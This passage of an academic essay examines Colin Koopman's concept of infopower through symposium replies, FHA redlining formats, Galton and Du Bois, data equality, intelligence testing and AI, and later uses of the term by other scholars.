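The legal use of the birth certificate already suggested that infopower is less clearly distinct from sovereign power than from discipline and biopower. Jennifer Forestal makes this point directly in one of the replies that follow Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*. She accepts that Koopman has distinguished fastening from normalizing and regulating, but doubts that he has distinguished it from forbidding.

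Forestal's examples are mundane. In August 2020, the University of Virginia required students to test negative for the coronavirus before returning to campus, but the website for ordering the test omitted some states, including New Jersey and Rhode Island, so students from those states could not comply. Until 2016, the Common Application, a form for applying to American universities, required applicants to choose "male" or "female" before they could continue. Forestal argues that these apparent accidents of formatting shut people out much as a prohibition would. She compares them with Alexis de Tocqueville's account of democratic tyranny, in which the majority leaves dissenters their lives and property but treats them as strangers.

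Koopman concedes that a form with two compulsory options looks much like a guard who admits only male heads of household, but argues that they work differently. Following Max Weber, he defines the sovereign by the monopoly of legitimate force, so sovereign power ultimately rests on physical violence. The power of Tocqueville's majority does not, and Koopman reads Tocqueville as anticipating Foucault's concept of discipline. Koopman also points to redlining, in which officials with clipboards and procedure manuals denied mortgages to Black families with very little violence.

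The reply separates the techniques but partly concedes the point about the operation. In the book, Koopman had said that if the power of information were a form of sovereignty, it would entirely lack prohibition and permission. The Common Application is hard to reconcile with that claim. Since his scheme lets two powers share an operation, he could have said that formats sometimes forbid. He also relies here on violence, whereas *Standard Forms of Power* relied on the legal side of sovereignty. The two are compatible only because courts can call on force.

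The Virginia case fits Koopman's idea of layers well. The university made a rule and presumably wanted students from New Jersey to be able to follow it, but the list of states on the website prevented them from doing so. Anyone who looked only at the rule would miss why they couldn't comply.

### Analysis, history and hindsight

In the Syndicate exchange, Verena Erlenbusch-Anderson, a philosopher who has written a genealogy of terrorism, notes that Koopman distinguishes infopower from other concepts in two ways. He uses analysis to separate it from Foucault's concepts, comparing techniques, operations and subjects, and history to separate it from the concepts of his own contemporaries.

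The main rivals to infopower are Gilles Deleuze's "control" and Bernard Harcourt's "expository power". Deleuze argued in 1990 that flexible, continuously adjusted forms of control were displacing Foucault's disciplinary institutions. Harcourt describes a digital society in which people willingly expose themselves to surveillance. Koopman accuses both, to different degrees, of "avant-gardism", or treating the politics of data as the product of the latest technology. He thinks they overlook how thoroughly information already shaped people's lives a century ago.

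If Koopman is right, theorists of digital power start their histories too late. Their concepts may still be correct, and may not differ from infopower, because a concept developed to explain smartphones might also apply to index cards.

Erlenbusch-Anderson worries that by setting infopower beside discipline and biopower as finished concepts, Koopman may be assuming that those two apply to the early twentieth-century United States, which Foucault did not study. If so, he is doing what he criticizes in others. She does not consider this a fatal flaw in the book, and she says that anyone who believes Foucault's concepts already cover the material should show that they do.

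Koopman agrees with her description of how he presented the argument, and says that a proper distinction needs both analysis and history. While writing the book, he repeatedly asked himself whether discipline and the other established concepts were enough. He found that they explained some aspects of his documents but not many of the most important ones, and he cites the joint article on birth certificates as proof that he had tried them. He also thinks it reasonable to assume provisionally, before investigating, that discipline is at work somewhere. These points answer most of her worry. He adds that conceptual analysis is crucial for distinguishing infopower from expository power, but he does not carry it out in the reply.

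Smith objects that birth certificates and personality tests may look like early information technology only because information technology came later. Computers gave people a new model for understanding almost everything, including the past. He compares this with Jorge Luis Borges's remark that every writer creates his own precursors, so that certain older authors look Kafkaesque only to those who have read Kafka. Smith also asks why infopower should begin with paper, when people had long marked identity on the body by circumcision, scarification and tattoos.

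Koopman's published reply to Smith discusses empirical method and the coexistence of different powers, but does not directly answer the point about hindsight. His other work helps to answer it in part. Genealogy concerns emergence more than origins, so an older tattoo or scar need not count as the start of infopower. Koopman also argues that abstract information was already part of everyday life when Shannon wrote in 1948.

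Hindsight is also less of a problem for a history of the present than for other kinds of history, since the genealogist chooses cases because of what came later. It is a problem, though, for Koopman's claim that these practices already formed one apparatus by 1938. For identity papers, the Children's Bureau's 1919 manual is good evidence that officials already expected one record to serve many purposes. It is much less clear that birth registrars, the psychologists who listed traits and the appraisers who graded neighbourhoods thought they were doing the same kind of work.

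## How Koopman and other scholars have developed the concept

The registrars, psychologists and appraisers in Koopman's history needed people to fill in their forms, and most people did. Several of his readers have asked why. The answer matters for the politics of infopower because people will not resist a power they welcome in the same way as one imposed on them.

### Desire and complicity

In the Syndicate exchange, Corey McCall argues that Koopman explains how institutions format people but not why so many people want to be formatted. He compares them to ordinary people in eighteenth-century France who sought *lettres de cachet*. They wrote to the authorities about their family quarrels because they wanted the king to act against someone who had wronged them, often a relative. McCall sees these petitioners as predecessors of today's influencers, who publish their everyday secrets and count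 the likes. Foucault wrote that power "makes people act and speak", and McCall finds this side of power missing from Koopman's book. Koopman notes that the philosopher Daniele Lorenzini made a similar suggestion in a review.

Koopman agrees that people take an active part in becoming informational persons, and he thinks his book already said so. It begins "We are swaddled in data", an image that allows for active participation because babies come to demand their swaddling. It also describes how eager people were to enrol in Social Security and to take personality tests. But Koopman resists the word "desire" and would rather study what people do, as Foucault did with discipline. A soldier is docile if he has learned his drill, whether or not he wants to be docile. Koopman says he does not know how to answer the question of desire for a teenager's TikTok feed or an academic's CV. He leaves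 it to historical research to find out whether desire belongs in the genealogy of data.

In *From Foucauldian Biopower to Infopower and Energopower*, Hasberg (2019) describes taking a personality test that summed her up in four letters and identifying strongly with the result. Reading Koopman persuaded her that psychologists had constructed what she took to be her real self. She presumably had no wish to be that type before she took the test, which supports Koopman, though she may well have wanted to learn something about herself.

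Koopman's word "eager" already refers to what people want, so he has not excluded desire altogether. Motives also matter for resistance. A tenant who gives a landlord her Social Security number because she needs the flat would probably stop if the law forbade landlords to ask, while a teenager who enjoys tending a profile would carry on. Both are filling in fields, so the difference would be easy to miss in a study of what they do. Koopman allows that desire might help explain people's attachment to technologies that treat them unjustly.

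Jennifer Forestal objects that Koopman directs his criticism mainly at the people who design formats, in places such as design labs and engineering firms, although formats also depend on the complicity of the people who use them. Volunteers carried out the birth-registration tests, people assessed their own personalities, and would-be estate agents learned racial appraisal from manuals. University departments likewise judge students and job applicants with forms that they probably did not create. Koopman agrees and says that this complicity is the greatest challenge.

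Complicity does not imply much control, however. *The Depth Conditions of Possibility* (Erkan, 2020) recounts from Koopman's book that the Census Bureau did not even mention the women's contribution to its registration project.

### Uniform formats and unequal loans

Forestal also suggests why people cooperate. She takes from Tocqueville the idea that citizens of democracies love equality so much that they will accept restrictions that apply to everyone. Social media profiles look much the same for all users. She thinks this sameness stops anyone from rising above the rest, and that this is why infopower's appeal endures.

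Koopman replies with the case of redlining. Because officials had to record a race for every house, they could favour some neighbourhoods over others. Forestal's own example is open to the same objection, since identical profiles make it easy to compare how many followers people have. But she was also explaining why people accept formats, and unequal results do not refute that explanation. People may accept a form because everyone has to fill it in, and learn only later what others do with the answers. Koopman himself wonders whether she is right that formats look innocent while they reproduce inequality.

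The procedure behind redlining began in private business. In the 1920s, real estate brokers were turning themselves into a profession and wanted a scientific way to price houses. A review in the Anthropology Book Forum describes how they included race in their method as a "valuation factor", along with swamp odours and traffic exhaust. In 1924, Frederick Babcock published a textbook, *The Appraisal of Real Estate*, arguing that racial and religious factors affected house values in ways an appraiser could calculate. Just over ten years later, he was chief underwriter of the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), the agency that guaranteed mortgages.

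In *The Political Theory of Data*, Koopman reconstructs the next steps from government manuals. In 1935, the FHA and the Works Progress Administration published instructions for surveying dwellings. Enumerators recorded up to 29 pieces of information about each dwelling on a "Form B". In Box N, they marked the household's race as white, Negro or other, and could choose only one. If any member of the household other than a servant was not white, they had to assign the household to that person's race. A white family with a live-in Black cook therefore counted as white, but a white woman and her Black husband counted as a Negro household.

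Once the survey results were in maps and tables, a valuator could look up the racial composition of a street without surveying it. He then used simple arithmetic to calculate the property's value on a "Report of Valuator". The rating for location depended partly on protection from "adverse influences". To assess this, the FHA's 1938 manual required him to find out whether "incompatible racial and social groups" lived in the surrounding area, and to predict whether they would "invade" the location. The FHA denied guarantees in Black and integrated neighbourhoods.

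The valuations then influenced the market they were supposed to measure. Buyers, sellers and agents took them into account when they decided what a house was worth, so prices tended to move as the appraisers had predicted. Lenders could then believe they were just following the market. The sociologist Rose Helper described this in 1969 as a self-fulfilling prophecy.

Political theorists who write about redlining have focused on institutions. Elizabeth Anderson, for example, argues for racial integration partly on the ground that the state did so much to create segregation. Koopman agrees that the state was responsible but thinks this account leaves out how officials did it. Before a distant bank could reject a street because of its race, someone had to assign the street a race, and Form B had no way to record a mixed household.

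Koopman also claims that the case shows formats exercising power independently of institutions, but this is less clear. The FHA helped write the survey manual and ran the mortgage programme that relied on such data. Babcock's textbook shows that racial appraisal did not start with the state, but Koopman classes appraisal formulas as algorithms. He also says that formats can cause harm even when everyone involved is trying to avoid it. That may be true, but redlining is a poor example, because officials who wrote of racial groups "invading" a neighbourhood were not trying to avoid harm.

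### From redlining to data equality

Koopman has since drawn a more general lesson from redlining. In an interview on the University of Oregon website, he raises two worries about data systems that people cannot opt out of. The first is that they restrict freedom. The second, which he thinks people more easily overlook, is that anything obligatory becomes "a terrain for potential inequality".

This changed the questions Koopman asks. Hasberg notes that in his 2019 chapter on personality, Koopman left others to contest whether people should be fastened by such formats. In his later work, he asks what would make data systems more equal.

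In *From Galton’s Pride to Du Bois’s Pursuit*, Koopman (2023) looks for an answer in the early history of data science. Francis Galton, the Victorian statistician who founded eugenics, set up a laboratory at London's International Health Exhibition in 1884. Visitors paid threepence to have their eyesight, reaction time, arm span and force of blow measured. Galton reported that the laboratory had measured 9,337 people, each in 17 ways. Each visitor took away a printed form with their results, and Galton kept a carbon copy.

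Koopman considers these forms more important than is usually recognized. Historians of statistics remember Galton for his work on correlation, but he could not have correlated anything without records in a consistent format. Galton's choice of data also limited what he could find. In *Hereditary Genius* (1869), he measured men's ability by their reputation and concluded that ability ran in families. This data could not show whether a judge's son had inherited his father's talent or his father's connections.

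Koopman contrasts Galton with W. E. B. Du Bois, the Black American sociologist who prepared data displays for an international exposition in 1900. He presents Du Bois as a precedent for "data equality", which means using data in ways that counter social hierarchies. Koopman needs such a precedent because few people would want to imitate his main historical examples, apart from birth certificates.

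In *Data Equals* (2025), Koopman develops a theory of data equality, drawing on Du Bois, Anderson and the pragmatist philosopher John Dewey. He argues that data technologies are failing democracy because people built them around a deficient notion of equality. In *Becoming Data Equals*, Botes (2026) explains that Koopman wants democratic equality within data, as well as in law and politics, and refuses to treat data as neutral material to be corrected afterwards.

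One of Koopman's chapter titles divides equal treatment into "Equitable Entry" and "Fair Processing", which appears to follow his distinction between formats and algorithms. In these terms, Box N would fail at entry, and better arithmetic by the valuator could not make up for it. Koopman tests his ideas on education technology, but the review *Becoming Data Equals* judges that his design agenda "remains predominantly conceptual". He has given designers a reason to examine their formats, but it is less certain that he has shown them how to choose better ones.

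### Intelligence tests and amoral AI

Education is also where American psychologists spread the intelligence test, the subject of Koopman's latest article on data politics, *Artificing intelligence* (2025). Koopman accepts that AI is intelligent but questions the assumption that intelligence by itself will help solve ethical and political problems. He thinks the many critics who argue that machines cannot really be intelligent are attacking the wrong claim.

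AI systems pass recognized tests of intelligence, but they also produce biased and discriminatory analyses. These facts seem contradictory only if we assume that intelligence brings good judgement. Koopman argues that the psychologists who designed intelligence tests deliberately separated intelligence from moral traits. Lewis Terman and others took the tests into schools in the 1920s, and decades of wide use made it natural to think that a test could measure intelligence in isolation from moral traits. Koopman holds that this made Alan Turing's work on machine intelligence viable in the 1950s and led to today's "amoral AI".

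The book's chapter on personality tests describes a similar change. Once psychologists could measure traits, the traits seemed as real as "inches or volts", in Koopman's phrase. Gordon Allport expected to get reliable numbers before anyone understood exactly what those numbers measured.

The history of intelligence testing explains well why a high score does not guarantee fairness, since the tests' designers did not measure moral traits. It explains less well why a particular system discriminates. If a lending program rejects applicants from Black neighbourhoods, the likelier cause is the records its developers used, and Koopman's work on redlining explains those records better than his work on IQ does.

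### What has happened to the word

In most of this later work, Koopman relies on the parts of infopower more than on the word itself. In *The Political Theory of Data*, he writes about "fastening" and "infopolitics" but does not use "infopower". He introduces the Galton article using "infopolitics" and "informational persons", and the abstract of the AI article contains none of these terms. The chapter titles of *Data Equals* refer to formats, algorithms and equality. But on the *books and articles* page of his website, he still gives "a genealogy of infopower" as an example of what Foucault's method can do.

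The change makes practical sense because someone who wants to fix an unfair form needs to know how it affects people, but does not need to decide whether infopower is a separate kind of power from discipline and biopower.

### Energy, extraction and a third gender

Other scholars have used the term "infopower" more readily. Hasberg, who works on energy systems, combines it with "energopower", the anthropologist Dominic Boyer's term for the role of fuel and electricity in political power. Boyer developed the concept while studying wind farms in southern Mexico, where a state-owned utility obstructed a community project. He does not consider energopower a distinct form of power and calls it "a hashtag if you will", whereas Koopman insists that infopower is distinct.

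Hasberg argues that renewable energy makes the two inseparable. Coal and oil can be stored until they are needed, so whoever controls the stores has power over the system. Wind and sunshine fluctuate, so operators have to coordinate electricity, heating and transport to balance supply with demand, and they depend on flows of data to do it. Control over information therefore takes on much of the role that control over storage used to have.

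This is a plausible argument about control, but Hasberg does not examine a particular format in the energy system. A company that withholds data from its competitors has power over communication, whereas Koopman wanted to study the formatting that precedes communication. To find infopower in his sense, a researcher would have to show, for instance, that a grid's registration form had no category for a cooperative that both produces and consumes electricity.

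Hasberg comes closer to applying the concept of infopower in her remarks on gender in Germany. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled that requiring a choice between two genders violated fundamental rights, and the government added a third option to identity documents. German job advertisements now carry the letters "m/w/d", for male, female and diverse. The concept draws attention to how a change to one field on identity documents spread to job advertisements, which the new option did not directly concern. She mentions the case only briefly and does not ask whether the third option changed how employers treat anyone. The case also involved resistance through the law, since people changed a format by going to court.

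Paur's *Infopower and the Ideology of Extraction* (2024) connects infopower with research on environmental justice. He borrows the idea of "extractive logic" from Lourdes Vera and her colleagues, who object to researchers treating data as a free resource with no obligations to the people and places it came from. One example is an outside team that documents pollution or other harms in a poor community without asking the residents how to define the data or what to use it for. This raises the question of what people get in return for their data, which Koopman rarely asks.

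Paur goes too far, though, in placing extraction at the core of infopower. The birth-registration campaign fastened people to their data but also gave them a document they could use.

Paur also describes a lie detector for migrants that researchers at the University of Arizona developed with money from the Department of Homeland Security. It records signals from a person's voice, body and eyes, and an algorithm sorts the person into green, yellow or red. Koopman's concept could be used to examine what "yellow" allows a border officer to do and whether a nervous but honest traveller can be rated green. But Paur discusses the system before he introduces infopower, and he worries that such software could make existing biases at the border seem objective. He uses infopower to name a general danger and does not test whether it explains this system better than an account of surveillance or biased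 software would.
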